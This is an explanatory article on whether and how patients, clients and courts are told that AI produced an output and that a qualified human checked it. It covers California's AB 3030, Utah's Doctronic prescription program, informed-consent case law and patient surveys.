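# Disclosing whether a qualified human has checked AI output in medicine and law

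## What a statement of human authority says

Doctors and lawyers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft messages, read scans, suggest treatments and write court filings. Whether they should tell the patient, client or court, and in what words, depends on law, professional ethics and, to a fair extent, local habit. Two kinds of statement can accompany an AI-assisted output, which is any message, report, recommendation or filing that an AI system wrote or helped to produce. An AI-use notice states that AI had a part in the work, without mentioning human checking. A statement of human authority states that a qualified person checked the work, or made the decision in it, and takes responsibility for it. An output can carry one of these statements, both or neither.

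Patients mostly do not know when AI has been used in their care, and so when to ask whether a qualified human has checked its output. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) compares two American surveys. The Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults in June 2026, and 16% said that a healthcare provider had used AI in their care; 46% did not know. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 81% of physicians reported AI in their practices. The real gap is probably smaller than the one between 16% and 81%, because the association counted 17 kinds of use, its total includes 9% of physicians who were unsure which ones their practice had, and a doctor who uses AI does not use it on every patient.

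### One message under four notices

At Stanford Health Care an AI tool drafts a plain-language explanation of a patient's test results, and a physician reads the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it, as Armitage reported in *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results* (2025). By law the raw results must reach the patient as soon as they are ready, often in technical language and before any doctor has explained them, so there is a lot of explaining to do. Suppose that a tool of this kind writes the following:

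> Your potassium is 5.4, slightly above the laboratory's normal range of 3.5 to 5.1. A small rise like this is common and often harmless. Please repeat the blood test in two weeks.

Suppose also that the patient takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug that can raise potassium. The message may still be right, but a doctor who considered the drug might want the repeat test sooner or change the dose, so it matters to the patient whether anyone with that knowledge checked the message.

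If a message arrives with no notice, the patient can't tell whether AI was used or whether anyone checked the output, and will probably assume that the doctor wrote it. Healio (2025) reported a study in which satisfaction hardly differed between people who were told that a human had written a reply and people who were told nothing about its author. Chowdhury, one of the researchers, took this to suggest that patients might assume a human is involved unless told otherwise. A notice may also be missing because the law doesn't require one. California's AB 3030, which covers AI-written patient messages, waives the notice once a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. A message without a notice could therefore come from a doctor who typed every word, a doctor who approved a draft, or a clinic that does not disclose its use of AI.

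A patient who sees "Written by AI" knows that AI produced the text but not whether anyone read it. The patient might reasonably guess that nobody did, even at Stanford, where someone does read it.

"Written by AI and reviewed by Dr T" tells the patient that AI wrote the text and that a named doctor reviewed it. UC San Diego Health uses a similar disclosure, "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*). The hospital's AI committee hesitated because doctors already use other shortcuts in their paperwork and mentioning AI might worry people, but it went ahead with an automated disclosure. Longhurst, Millen and Tai-Seale (2025), in *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications*, add that hundreds of other institutions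 have since adopted the same drafting tool without clear guidelines on telling patients. The wording doesn't specify what the review involved. Dr T may have opened the medication list, or may have only read the draft for tone before sending it, and an automated sentence would presumably look the same in both cases.

"Written by Dr T with AI support" names Dr T as the author but doesn't specify the support, which could be anything from correcting spelling to writing the entire first draft. It can describe the same process as the notice about review, in which the tool writes a draft and Dr T changes two words and sends it. It can also describe a doctor who noticed the lisinopril, chose two weeks for that reason and used the software only for the wording. A patient would care which of these happened but has no way to tell.

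### Two facts that come apart

The four notices concern two separate facts: that AI had a part in the work, and that a qualified human answers for the result. Neither fact implies the other. A doctor who writes a message without AI still answers for it, and a public chatbot can explain potassium with no doctor involved.

The human fact combines an act (someone read, checked or decided) with a responsibility (someone will answer if it goes wrong). Usually one person supplies both, but the two can be separated, as a prescription program in Utah shows. Since January 2026 a chatbot from the company Doctronic has handled renewals of existing prescriptions for residents of the state. The program operates under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.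 Before the chatbot discusses a renewal, Doctronic must tell the user its name and contact details, that the user is dealing with generative AI, how it will use the data, and where to complain. The required disclosures do not include a reviewer's name. According to Drug Topics (2026), the new prescription carries the name of a Doctronic physician. The agreement provides for a clinician whose only role is "being the named prescriber", and the state agrees not to enforce certain conduct rules against that clinician. A patient may therefore see an AI-use notice at the start and a doctor's name at the end without knowing whether the doctor read the request.

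### Levels of human involvement

How much a statement of human authority can truthfully claim depends on what the human did. Five arrangements cover most of current practice.

| Level | What happens to the potassium message | A notice that would be true |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts alone | The system sends it; no clinician is involved | "Written by AI. No clinician has read this." |
| A human can be reached | The system sends it; the patient may ask for a doctor | "Written by AI. Reply to ask for a doctor." |
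| A human reads before sending | Dr T reads the draft and can correct or discard it | "Written by AI and reviewed by Dr T" |
| A human decides with AI advice | The system proposes a repeat test; Dr T decides whether to order it | "Dr T ordered this test after an AI recommendation." |
| A human writes with AI help | Dr T writes the message; the system shortens it | "Written by Dr T with AI support" |

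When AI acts alone, the honest disclosure is that there is no human authority behind its answer. Chatbots seldom disclose this. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health care. The models recommended a professional in 85% of the answers, which is useful but does not amount to a disclaimer. Only 11% of the answers included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical recommendations. The disclaimer appeared in 14% of answers to patients or caregivers and 6% of answers to clinicians.

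People can easily take the option of asking for a human to mean that a human has already checked the output. Doctronic's patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal to one. That helps people who suspect a problem, but the patient on lisinopril, who has just read that the rise is "often harmless", has no particular reason to ask.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes the clearest design for having a physician read AI output before it is sent. An experimental system called g-AMIE interviews the patient but withholds any individual diagnosis or plan. A primary care physician then opens the case in a separate interface, edits where necessary and explicitly authorizes the advice before the patient receives any of it.

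When a physician reviews a decision matters as much as whether one does. For Doctronic's first 250 patients, a physician must review each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every decision afterwards, and from then on physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. "Reviewed by a physician" would be true for all of the first 1,250 patients, but for 1,000 of them the review would come too late to stop the order. In the last phase, it would be false for at least nine patients in ten. Tanner reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026) that the program had not reached that phase by November 2026, when a licensed practitioner still authorized every request.

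The two remaining levels are a human deciding with AI advice and a human writing with AI help. In the first, the AI contributes to the substance of the decision, and the doctor might have decided differently without it. In the second, it contributes wording. The levels can overlap, since a draft that already contains "repeat in two weeks" gives advice as well as wording.

An official scale exists for medical software in the United States, though it serves billing. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, part of the American Medical Association's code set for medical services and revised in May 2026, sorts software by its output. Assistive software supplies clinically relevant data that a physician must interpret. Augmentative software derives something new, such as a risk score, without drawing a conclusion. Autonomous software reaches its own interpretation, at one of three levels:

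- At Level I, a physician must accept or reject the recommendation.
- At Level II, the physician gets a reasonable opportunity to stop the action before it happens.
- At Level III, the software starts the action and continues unless a physician steps in.

At Level II, a physician who never opens the alert has in effect consented. It would be accurate to describe this as "under physician oversight", but a patient would probably take the phrase to mean more than it does.

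### Who receives the statement

Patients use the statement to decide how far to rely on advice and whom to call about it. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a Gallup poll which found that human oversight makes many patients comfortable with AI taking part in clinical decisions. A lawyer's client uses the statement in the same way, but is also paying for the lawyer's judgement and may want to know how much of it went into the letter. Some judges ask for a certification, a signed statement that a person has verified a filing, because the court needs someone it can hold responsible for the contents.

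The next clinician needs to know whether a human has checked AI output to decide what to verify. Stanford University (2026) described a pilot in which AI drafted summaries of hospital stays. One draft mentioned a patient's anemia, which was not central to the stay but which the primary care team needed to know about. The physician who received the draft had not been fully aware of it. If that physician has checked the line, the primary care doctor can act on it. Otherwise, the doctor needs to look up the blood count first. Similarly, Doctronic must label each AI renewal for pharmacists in the Utah program, on the theory that they will check a renewal more carefully if they know it came from AI.

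Regulators want review rates more than labels on whether a human checked the output. Doctronic's monthly reports to the state must give the number of accepted and denied requests that a physician reviewed, and how often the physician and the software agreed. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* lists other users of such labels: physicians who need to know how much oversight a product requires, and insurers who match payment to what the software does.

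### What "qualified" means

In medicine and law, a qualified reviewer is someone licensed to practise, whereas in everyday speech it is anyone who knows the subject. The licensing authority admits people after training and examination, limits what they may do and where, and can withdraw the licence. A patient who reads "reviewed by Dr T" can look Dr T up and complain to a board, and Dr T could lose the licence.

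*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) explains that state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic program, on the ground that refills are "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners" and that each one calls for a fresh clinical assessment. A notice that AI was being used would not have met that objection. The state had agreed not to enforce its rules on unlawful conduct against renewals by the program's chatbot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the program already met the standard of care. Both sides based their arguments on the role of a licensed human, but they disagreed over whether later phases could issue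 renewals without a physician reviewing them first.

A licence does not guarantee the relevant knowledge. A dermatologist may lawfully answer the potassium message while being out of practice with potassium problems. The five AI specialists who oversee the Utah program may have the knowledge to judge its software well, but they are not doctors and cannot sign a prescription.

Ordinary AI labelling has a different purpose from a statement of human authority. Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, the duty to mark AI content concerns how the content was produced, not who created it, PPC Land reports. Published text on matters of public interest needs no AI-use notice if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for it (European Commission, 2026). A publisher can meet both conditions without a licence. The rule also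 does not cover the potassium message, because "published" means available to a fairly large and indeterminate number of readers.

### Review, nominal review and automation bias

Human review means a qualified person reads and checks AI output before anyone uses or sends it. Dr T reviews the potassium message by comparing it with the laboratory report and the medication list, and is free to rewrite it.

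In a nominal review, the reviewer is too rushed, too poorly informed or too powerless to change the result, but the record looks the same as it would after a real check. If Dr T clears forty drafts between two appointments without opening a chart, the system still logs forty reviews. For published text, the law firm Stephenson Harwood reads the European Commission's guidelines as requiring substantive review, not a cursory check. It also notes that the exemption is lost if AI materially changes the text after sign-off.

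A clinical decision support system is software that gives clinicians predictions or recommendations about a patient's care. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) mentions a familiar example, software that automatically interprets electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The recommendation goes to the doctor, and the patient may never see it.

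Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect even a sincere and unhurried review. Dr T has ten minutes, opens the chart, reads "common and often harmless", finds it plausible, and overlooks the lisinopril two lines further down. "Reviewed by Dr T" would be true every time this happened, and how often it happens is an empirical question.

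## Whether patients are owed the statement

American arguments for telling patients about AI mostly start from informed consent, the legal doctrine that a doctor must give a patient enough information to accept or refuse a treatment. This includes anything that would matter to a reasonable person's choice, and courts have sometimes included who does the work. AI now does part of the work of diagnosis and advice, so patients seem to have a right to know about it. They may have a stronger right to know whether a qualified human checked its output.

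### The reasonable-patient test

The test comes from *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Jerry Canterbury, who was nineteen, had severe back pain, and the neurosurgeon William Spence operated on his spine in February 1959. Spence did not mention a risk of paralysis, which he later put at about 1%. When Canterbury's mother asked if the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. The day after surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. Nine years later he still needed crutches. Spence testified that mentioning such a small risk was bad practice because it might scare patients out of surgery they needed.

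The D.C. Circuit held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it in deciding whether to have the treatment. Lawyers call such information material. Most courts at the time would have asked whether other doctors mentioned the risk, but the D.C. Circuit rejected that test because it would let the profession decide how much patients may know. Under its standard, the doctor does not have to guess at one patient's private worries, but cannot rely on a personal view of what is good for patients either. The court also declined to require "full" disclosure, since no doctor could discuss every remote risk and few patients would want it. The topics it listed were the hazards of the treatment, the alternatives, and the likely result of doing nothing, but not how the doctor arrived at the recommendation.

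A patient who sues must also prove that the undisclosed risk occurred and caused harm, and that a prudent person who knew of it would have refused. This is hard to prove in a complaint about AI. In the case of the potassium message, the patient on lisinopril would have to show that the advice was wrong, that it caused an injury, and that a prudent patient who knew about the software would have rejected it.

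American states divide roughly evenly between this test and the older standard, which requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would, according to Cohen (2020) in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*. The older standard gives little guidance on a new technology, because doctors do not yet have a usual practice on whether to disclose it. Some states also limit the legal duty to surgery and other invasive procedures, so it would not cover a message about a blood test.

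### When somebody else does the work

The best precedents for AI are cases in which someone other than the person the patient expected provided the care. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a New Jersey patient said he had asked for Dr Pirozzi, a urologist, to remove his kidney stones. Pirozzi was off duty, so two colleagues operated. Their group usually decided who would operate just before surgery, and neither colleague knew that Pirozzi's name was on the consent form. The state's supreme court held that a patient has a right to know who will operate. It allowed a claim against Pirozzi for breaking his agreement and his duty to the patient, and it treated his colleagues' operation as battery, the legal wrong of touching someone without consent. The court added that a patient may agree to surgery by a supervised trainee, but that the consent form should reflect that choice.

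Cohen compares it with two other cases. In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), Oklahoma's supreme court required a surgeon to get consent before a non-doctor performs significant parts of an operation and thereby exposes the patient to a greater risk of injury. In *Grabowski v. Quigley* (1996), a Pennsylvania court let a patient sue for battery because another surgeon had begun a back operation before the patient's chosen surgeon arrived. The battery claim did not require the patient to prove any medical injury.

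Surgery is an awkward comparison for AI that gives advice, because patients expect a particular person to operate on them more than they expect a particular person to do the reasoning behind advice. An outsourced reading of a scan is a closer comparison. Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, counts such readings among the situations in which courts already treat the decision-maker's identity as important to the patient's autonomy. In a malpractice case described in *Radiology Today*, the patient's attorney asked a radiologist whether he had told the patient that no neuroradiologist was available to read a spinal scan. The radiologist did not think he had a duty to seek a specialist's opinion on a scan that looked normal to him.

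Cohen uses a hypothetical case to test whether the argument about surgery extends to medical advice. A patient consults a famous diagnostician, Dr House, but a junior colleague makes the diagnosis without the patient's knowledge. Cohen thinks a claim might succeed in a state that does not limit consent claims to surgery, but worries that such examples are persuasive because we suspect poor care, not because the patient wasn't told. The comparison with AI is stronger the more automatically the doctor adopts the software's recommendation. Another difficulty is that most courts have rejected claims that a surgeon should have disclosed inexperience, although Wisconsin's supreme court accepted one in *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996). A patient may therefore have a right to know who is operating but not that it is the surgeon's first attempt.

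### The Algorithmic Disclosure Rule

Rodriguez, writing in the *Michigan Law Review*, imagines a patient whose trusted doctor reports that an MRI shows no tumor. Weeks later the patient learns that an algorithm had ruled out the cancer. Rodriguez argues that nonhuman judgment is itself a material fact under *Canterbury*, and proposes an Algorithmic Disclosure Rule that would require telling patients about AI once it goes from being a background tool to a "meaningful participant" in a judgment about diagnosis or treatment. In radiology, software already sorts the queue of scans, flags suspected abnormalities and supplies first impressions that guide where the radiologist looks. Since the rule covers influence as well as final decisions, it would presumably still apply when a doctor signs the report.

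Under the rule, the doctor would not have to explain how the algorithm works, the patient would get no veto over its use, and the hospital would not have to keep a human-only alternative. Rodriguez would put the rule into practice through professional guidance, hospital policy, product labelling, and the leaflets and tools that help patients decide.

Software that only shortened Dr T's message would probably count as a background tool, but software that proposed repeating the test in two weeks contributed to the judgment, even if Dr T agreed. Cases between these are harder to classify. Suppose software flags a shadow on a scan that the radiologist would have noticed anyway. Two honest radiologists could disagree about whether the flag contributed to the diagnosis, and automation bias makes it hard for either to be sure.

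Courts have not adopted such a rule. Cohen's best reading of current doctrine is that a doctor is generally not liable for failing to mention AI that helped form a recommendation. A claim looks more plausible when the patient asks and the doctor gives a false answer, when the system is especially opaque, when it has an outsized role in the decision, or when the hospital uses it to save money instead of improving care. The law professor Sara Gerke took much the same view five years later in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) and noted that there was little case law.

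### What patients want to know

Whether AI use is material depends partly on what patients care about, and surveys leave no doubt that they want to be told. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, report the Pew survey of June 2026, in which 72% of adults called it extremely or very important that a provider tell them about AI in their care. The share who thought they should hear about a particular use depended on the task:

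| Use of AI | Should be told |
|---|---|
| Analyzing scans | 81% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% |
| Explaining lab results | 80% |
| Taking notes at an appointment | 72% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% |

The last row shows why these figures cannot settle the legal question. More than half of adults want to know that software booked their appointment, but hardly anyone would refuse an operation because of it. People can want to know something without giving it weight in a decision about treatment. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* cites a survey finding that 60% of American adults would be uncomfortable with a physician who relied on AI. That comes somewhat closer to the legal test, but people put up with a good deal of discomfort to get treated.

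Demand for disclosure can be higher among patients asked about a specific service. Briody, Singh and colleagues found in *Disclosure of AI Use in Radiology* that 96% of respondents at one center wanted to know if AI interpreted their imaging. Most also wanted to give consent, 53.4% in writing and 33.6% verbally. The questionnaire was voluntary, so people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to fill it in.

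People also want to know about the human overseeing the AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* reports that the public is open to AI doing medical tasks but largely opposed to its working without human oversight. For *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025) ran online focus groups with 42 patients in late 2022. Twenty-eight thought it important to hear about every use of AI in their care, and 31 thought it important that the provider explain how a decision followed from the AI's result. Participants also asked who was overseeing the tool.

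### How many doctors use it

Pew's finding that 16% of adults knew of AI in their care is not directly comparable with the 81% figure for physicians in the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which is labeled "awareness or use". Excluding physicians who were unsure what their practice offered lowers that figure to 72%. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), nevertheless described all 81% as physicians who "use AI".

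Even the 72% includes many uses that a patient would never notice. The most common use, at 39%, was summarizing research and standards of care. Only 19% of physicians used AI to draft replies to patients and 17% to assist with diagnosis. This 17% is a share of doctors and Pew's 16% is a share of patients, so their similarity doesn't show that patients are well informed either. The large group in the Pew survey who could not tell whether AI had played any part in their care is better evidence that patients are uninformed. Yam and colleagues found that people with postgraduate degrees were about as unsure as people who had not gone past high school. Among those who knew of a use, only 22% felt they understood it very or extremely well.

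Doctors seem less interested in disclosure than patients are. The AMA survey asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much they would increase trust in AI and the likelihood of adopting it. Physicians ranked clear rules on liability first and new rules on disclosure to patients last, just behind new rules on consent. The ranking was about adoption, though, so a doctor could put disclosure last and still think patients are owed it. Bruce (2026) reported in *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* that the chief health information officer of Mass General Brigham, the head of the company K Health and a cardiologist from the federal research agency ARPA-H were still debating that question in September 2026.

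### Sorting uses by risk and by what the patient can do

*Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, by Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu (*JAMA*, 2025), proposes a way to decide which uses of AI to tell patients about. As Ashoo quotes it, the duty to notify depends on how serious the physical risk is and on whether patients have "a meaningful opportunity to exercise agency" in response. The framework covers tools under human oversight, because Mello, Char and Xu considered autonomous AI rare in health care.

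Patients can exercise agency by opting out of a tool or by behaving differently once they know about it. Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down*, a critique of the framework, explains that the ability to behave differently justifies two of its recommendations, notices on AI-drafted emails to patients and on AI-written clinical summaries. A patient who knows that AI drafted an email may question something odd in it. A daughter who knows that AI wrote her mother's nursing summary may check it for mistakes and alert the next nurse. On this view, the patient with high potassium should get an AI-use notice even though Dr T has read the draft.

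Informing patients about an AI tool and asking for their consent need different justifications. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, reserve consent for uses that leave the patient a real choice, such as whether to talk to a mental health chatbot before booking a therapy appointment. They contrast this with a medical record system that flags patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Neither patients nor clinicians can normally opt out of the alert, so asking for consent would be meaningless, but a hospital could still tell patients that the system exists.

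### Objections to telling patients

Clinicians use many aids that they never mention to patients. For years, hospitals have used software to read electrocardiograms, and doctors look up treatments in online references. Cohen adds half-remembered lectures and the results of the last thirty patients, and observes that most people would find it odd if a doctor recited all this. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, puts decision support software in the same class and concludes that not disclosing it is no moral failing. One reply is that *Canterbury* rejected professional habit as the measure of what patients should be told, so the habit proves little where *Canterbury* applies. Another is that AI, unlike a half-remembered lecture, produces a conclusion about the particular patient. But electrocardiogram software does too,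 so anyone who wants AI disclosed for that reason should probably want the older software disclosed as well.

Hatherley also denies that patients' preferences can create a duty to disclose. In a homophobic society many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but that would not oblige doctors to disclose their sexuality. This defeats any argument that infers a duty from a survey alone. It is a weaker objection to the argument from substituted surgeons, which rests on an interest in knowing who is doing the work, and courts have already accepted that interest as legitimate.

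Some survey evidence supports the complaint that patients can do nothing with a notice. In a survey by Yam and colleagues, 53% of adults said they had little or no say over AI in their care. The daughter checking the nursing summary is the best answer to the complaint, but it assumes a relative with time, access to the record and some idea of what belongs in it. Stanford Law School calls this part of the framework an "agency paradox" and points out that the same article argues elsewhere against broad disclosure. The patient with high potassium would be in a weaker position than the daughter. The label "Written by AI" might prompt the patient to reread the message, but rereading it will not reveal that lisinopril raises potassium. Knowing that no doctor has read the message would give the patient a reason to phone one.

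Patients may also receive so many notices that they stop reading them. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Mello and colleagues warned that announcing every tool is impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust. There is some evidence for this concern. Physicians in the AMA survey reported an average of 2.3 uses of AI each, and Ashoo cites federal data showing that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI built into their records in 2024. Patients already sign long forms at the front desk that they rarely read or understand, and Spector-Bagdady and London note that the only alternative to signing is often to go without care at that clinic. A threshold like Rodriguez's or a test like Mello's would reduce the number of notices but would leave out some uses that the public says it wants to hear about. A statement of human authority has an advantage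 here because one doctor can be responsible for a decision that involves six AI tools.

The most serious worry is that disclosure shifts responsibility onto the patient. Hatherley fears that hospitals and developers could protect themselves by arguing that a patient who was told about the risk accepted it. If a system performs badly on new groups of patients, the remedy is to fix, restrict or withdraw it, and warning people does none of these. Spector-Bagdady and London agree that consent cannot excuse using a tool the doctor has good reason to think faulty. In law, a duty to inform need not replace the duty to provide good care, and *Canterbury* itself treated disclosure as an addition to skilful treatment. But a hospital's lawyers might still find a signed AI notice useful. A statement naming the doctor who answers for the result would be much harder to use against the patient. It could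 be used against the doctor, however, if it drew attention away from the hospital that chose the software, which may be partly why physicians want liability settled first.

### Which statement the arguments support

The substitution cases support a statement of human authority more directly than they support an AI-use notice. The patient in *Perna* wanted to know which surgeon would operate and had no complaint about the instruments. Rodriguez's MRI patient is in a similar position, upset to discover that the doctor did not do the reasoning. "AI helped to read your scan" would not have revealed that, because it would be equally true if a radiologist had studied every image before running the software. The Algorithmic Disclosure Rule's stated aim is for patients to know "who—or what" exercised authority over their care, but acknowledging only the use of AI would seem to satisfy the rule without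 telling them who did.

Other arguments do favor an AI-use notice. A patient who can decline a chatbot needs to know that it is a chatbot, and a patient who asks about AI is owed a true answer, whoever signed the report. It also still matters that the tool behind the advice is unproven, even if a doctor has signed off. Cohen gives the example of a doctor who consults a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy. A reasonable patient would want to know that, even if the doctor was willing to take the blame.

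Patients should therefore be told both that AI shaped the advice and that a doctor approved it, though the case for the statement about the doctor is stronger. "Reviewed by Dr T" is not necessarily enough. The patient's interest in *Perna* was in who actually did the work, so disclosing a nominal review this way would mislead the patient as much as silence would.

### If the software is more accurate than the doctor

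Some of the case for human sign-off may weaken as AI improves. In 2018, after a trial with 900 participants, the Food and Drug Administration allowed the sale of IDx-DR, software that screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It advises either referral to a specialist or another screening in 12 months, and no clinician has to interpret the image. If software does such a job better than the available doctor, the doctor's approval gives the patient little more reason to believe the result, and overruling the software could make the result less accurate.

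Cohen gives a legal version of this view. Doctors prescribe drugs without knowing the details of the trials, because regulatory approval gives them good reason to trust the product. Similarly, they might have to disclose their reliance on AI only where it lacked comparable evidence, and the duty would shrink as testing improved. Cohen is not fully convinced, and asks why a legislature that wanted AI tested would not simply require testing. Hatherley adds that avoiding an algorithm that outperforms people is irrational, so a "reasonable" patient would not do it.

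A system that is accurate on average can still give a bad answer in a particular case. Software that never receives the medication list cannot account for lisinopril, however well it interprets potassium. Calling an answer accurate also assumes agreement on the goal. Hatherley describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how long patients were likely to live, though some patients would accept a shorter life for more comfort. Hatherley argues that a doctor who knows what the system favors can discuss the options with the patient. That seems correct, but it depends on a doctor actually doing so, and the patient can count on it only if someone truthfully says that a doctor made the decision.

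The courts also divide on this point. In *Hurley* the court was concerned about a heightened risk of injury, which would disappear if the substitute were safer than the surgeon. In *Perna* the court thought the switch itself wronged the patient, although it conceded that a claim might fail without damages. On *Hurley*'s reasoning, the duty would weaken as the software improves. Under *Perna*, the patient would still have a claim to know who is responsible for the result, and a clinic could meet that claim without having a doctor read every output, provided it did not say one had.

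## Health laws on when patients must be told

Courts have not settled whether informed consent covers AI, so clinics have to look mainly to statutes for their duties. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI in medicine, as Tanner notes, and the states are writing their own. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* counts more than 280 health AI bills in 2026, 33 of which have become law across 22 states. It lists mandatory disclaimers among the main themes. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told hospitals to expect a patchwork of rules for the next year or two.

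State laws already differ on whether human review removes the duty to tell patients about AI. If a clinician reviews an AI-written message, California no longer requires that the patient be told about the AI, but Texas still does.

### California's AB 3030 as a series of questions

AB 3030 took effect on January 1, 2025. It covers only what patients must be told about AI-written messages, and leaves limits on what AI may decide to other laws, such as SB 1120. The act, published as the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), is short enough for a clinic to apply by asking a few questions in order:

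1. Is the sender a health facility, a clinic, or the office of a solo physician or group practice? If not, the act does not apply.
2. Did generative AI produce the message? If not, the act does not apply.
3. Does the message concern the patient's health status? If it is purely administrative, it needs no notice.
4. Has a licensed or certified health care provider read and reviewed it? If so, it needs no notice.
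5. Otherwise, the message must include both an AI-use notice and instructions for reaching a human.

AB 3030 does not list technology companies among the senders it covers. A patient who pastes a potassium result into a public chatbot therefore gets no protection from the law, even if the answer is identical to what the clinic would have sent.

Generative AI means software that creates new content, such as text, audio or images. Metnick, Spinelli and Watson (2024), in *California Passes Law Regulating Generative AI Use in Healthcare*, contrast this with software that makes predictions or recommendations about existing data. The act would therefore not cover software that only calculates a patient's risk of kidney failure, but it would cover an AI-written message explaining the score to the patient.

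The act applies to "patient clinical information", which means information about the patient's health status. It doesn't cover scheduling, billing or other clerical matters. Metnick and colleagues say the act is limited this way because errors can do more harm in messages about care.

The position of the notice depends on the medium:

| Kind of message | Where the notice goes |
|---|---|
| Letter, email or other occasional message | Prominently at the beginning |
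| Continuous online exchange, such as a telehealth chat | Prominently on display throughout |
| Audio | Spoken at the start and again at the end |
| Video | Prominently on display throughout |

The act does not specify the wording of the notice, so "Written by AI" would presumably be enough. The instructions must clearly explain how to contact a human provider, a clinic employee, or another "appropriate person". The patient on lisinopril could follow them and reach a receptionist. The act sets no time limit for a reply.

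California enforces AB 3030 through its existing licensing rules for hospitals and clinics, while physicians answer to the Medical Board of California or the Osteopathic Medical Board. The act sets no fine and does not mention lawsuits by patients. In its *Legislative Analysis* (2024), the Medical Board of California expected that handling complaints about its licensees would probably have minor costs. Complaints are a weak way to enforce this duty because a patient who gets an unreviewed AI message without a notice has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

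### Three messages to the same patient

Suppose a California clinic uses a generative tool to write all its messages to a patient with high potassium. The tool writes an appointment reminder: "Your blood test is on Tuesday at 9 a.m." This message is administrative, so it needs no notice, even if nobody has read it. If the tool adds "because your potassium was high", the reminder also concerns the patient's health. The act has no special rule for mixed messages, so a careful clinic would either add the notice or have a nurse read the reminder first.

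Next, the tool automatically sends the patient an explanation of the 5.4 result. The message is clinical and no licensed person has reviewed it, so it must open with a prominent notice that AI generated it and tell the patient how to reach a human. "This message was generated by artificial intelligence. To speak to our staff, call the clinic" would probably satisfy both requirements. If the explanation appears in a chat window, the notice must stay on the screen.

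If Dr T reads the same explanation before it goes out and changes nothing, the clinic can leave out the notice and the contact instructions, because the exemption removes both duties. The patient then sees only the same three sentences about potassium.

Anyone with a licence or certificate under the state's laws on the health professions can be the reviewer, including nurses and pharmacists, so it need not be Dr T. The act does not require the reviewer to know the patient or to have seen the chart.

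### Inferring review from silence

If a clinic sends a clinical message without a notice, a patient who knows AB 3030 could infer that either a person wrote the message or a licensed provider reviewed it, as long as the clinic obeys the law. But the patient also has to know the act's limits, since it doesn't require a notice on unreviewed appointment reminders or on answers from companies it doesn't cover.

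Few patients are likely to infer from a missing notice that a licensed person reviewed the message. Besides the adults in the Pew survey who were unsure about AI in their care, Ashoo cites another 37% who thought it had never played a part. Someone who assumes that no AI is involved will not make that inference, and even a patient who does has no reviewer's name to look up.

AB 3030 requires a notice of AI use only when no licensed person has reviewed the message, so a notice suggests that the message went unreviewed. But the notice doesn't have to say this, and a clinic may put the same notice on reviewed messages. A patient who gets one therefore still can't be sure whether a qualified person checked the AI output, and the act never requires the clinic to tell them.

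### Why California exempts reviewed messages

The exemption gives clinics an incentive to review AI output, because they can lawfully leave the AI label off a message if a licensed person has read it. According to Metnick and colleagues, several state medical associations supported the exemption because they feared that providers would otherwise miss out on AI's time savings. The exemption also reduces the number of notices patients have to read. And a doctor who has read a draft and chosen to send it has arguably adopted it, as if signing a letter that someone else typed.

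California seems to have considered requiring a label on AI-generated messages that a human had reviewed, rather than exempting them from the notice. An amendment of June 27, 2024 added the exemption to the bill. The Medical Board of California's analysis of the amended bill lists the exemption but also describes a duty to label reviewed written messages as "generated by generative artificial intelligence and reviewed by a human". The two provisions conflict, and the enacted text contains only the exemption, so the label was probably left over from an earlier draft. If so, legislators replaced a label that would have disclosed both AI use and human review with an exemption under which patients need not be told of either.

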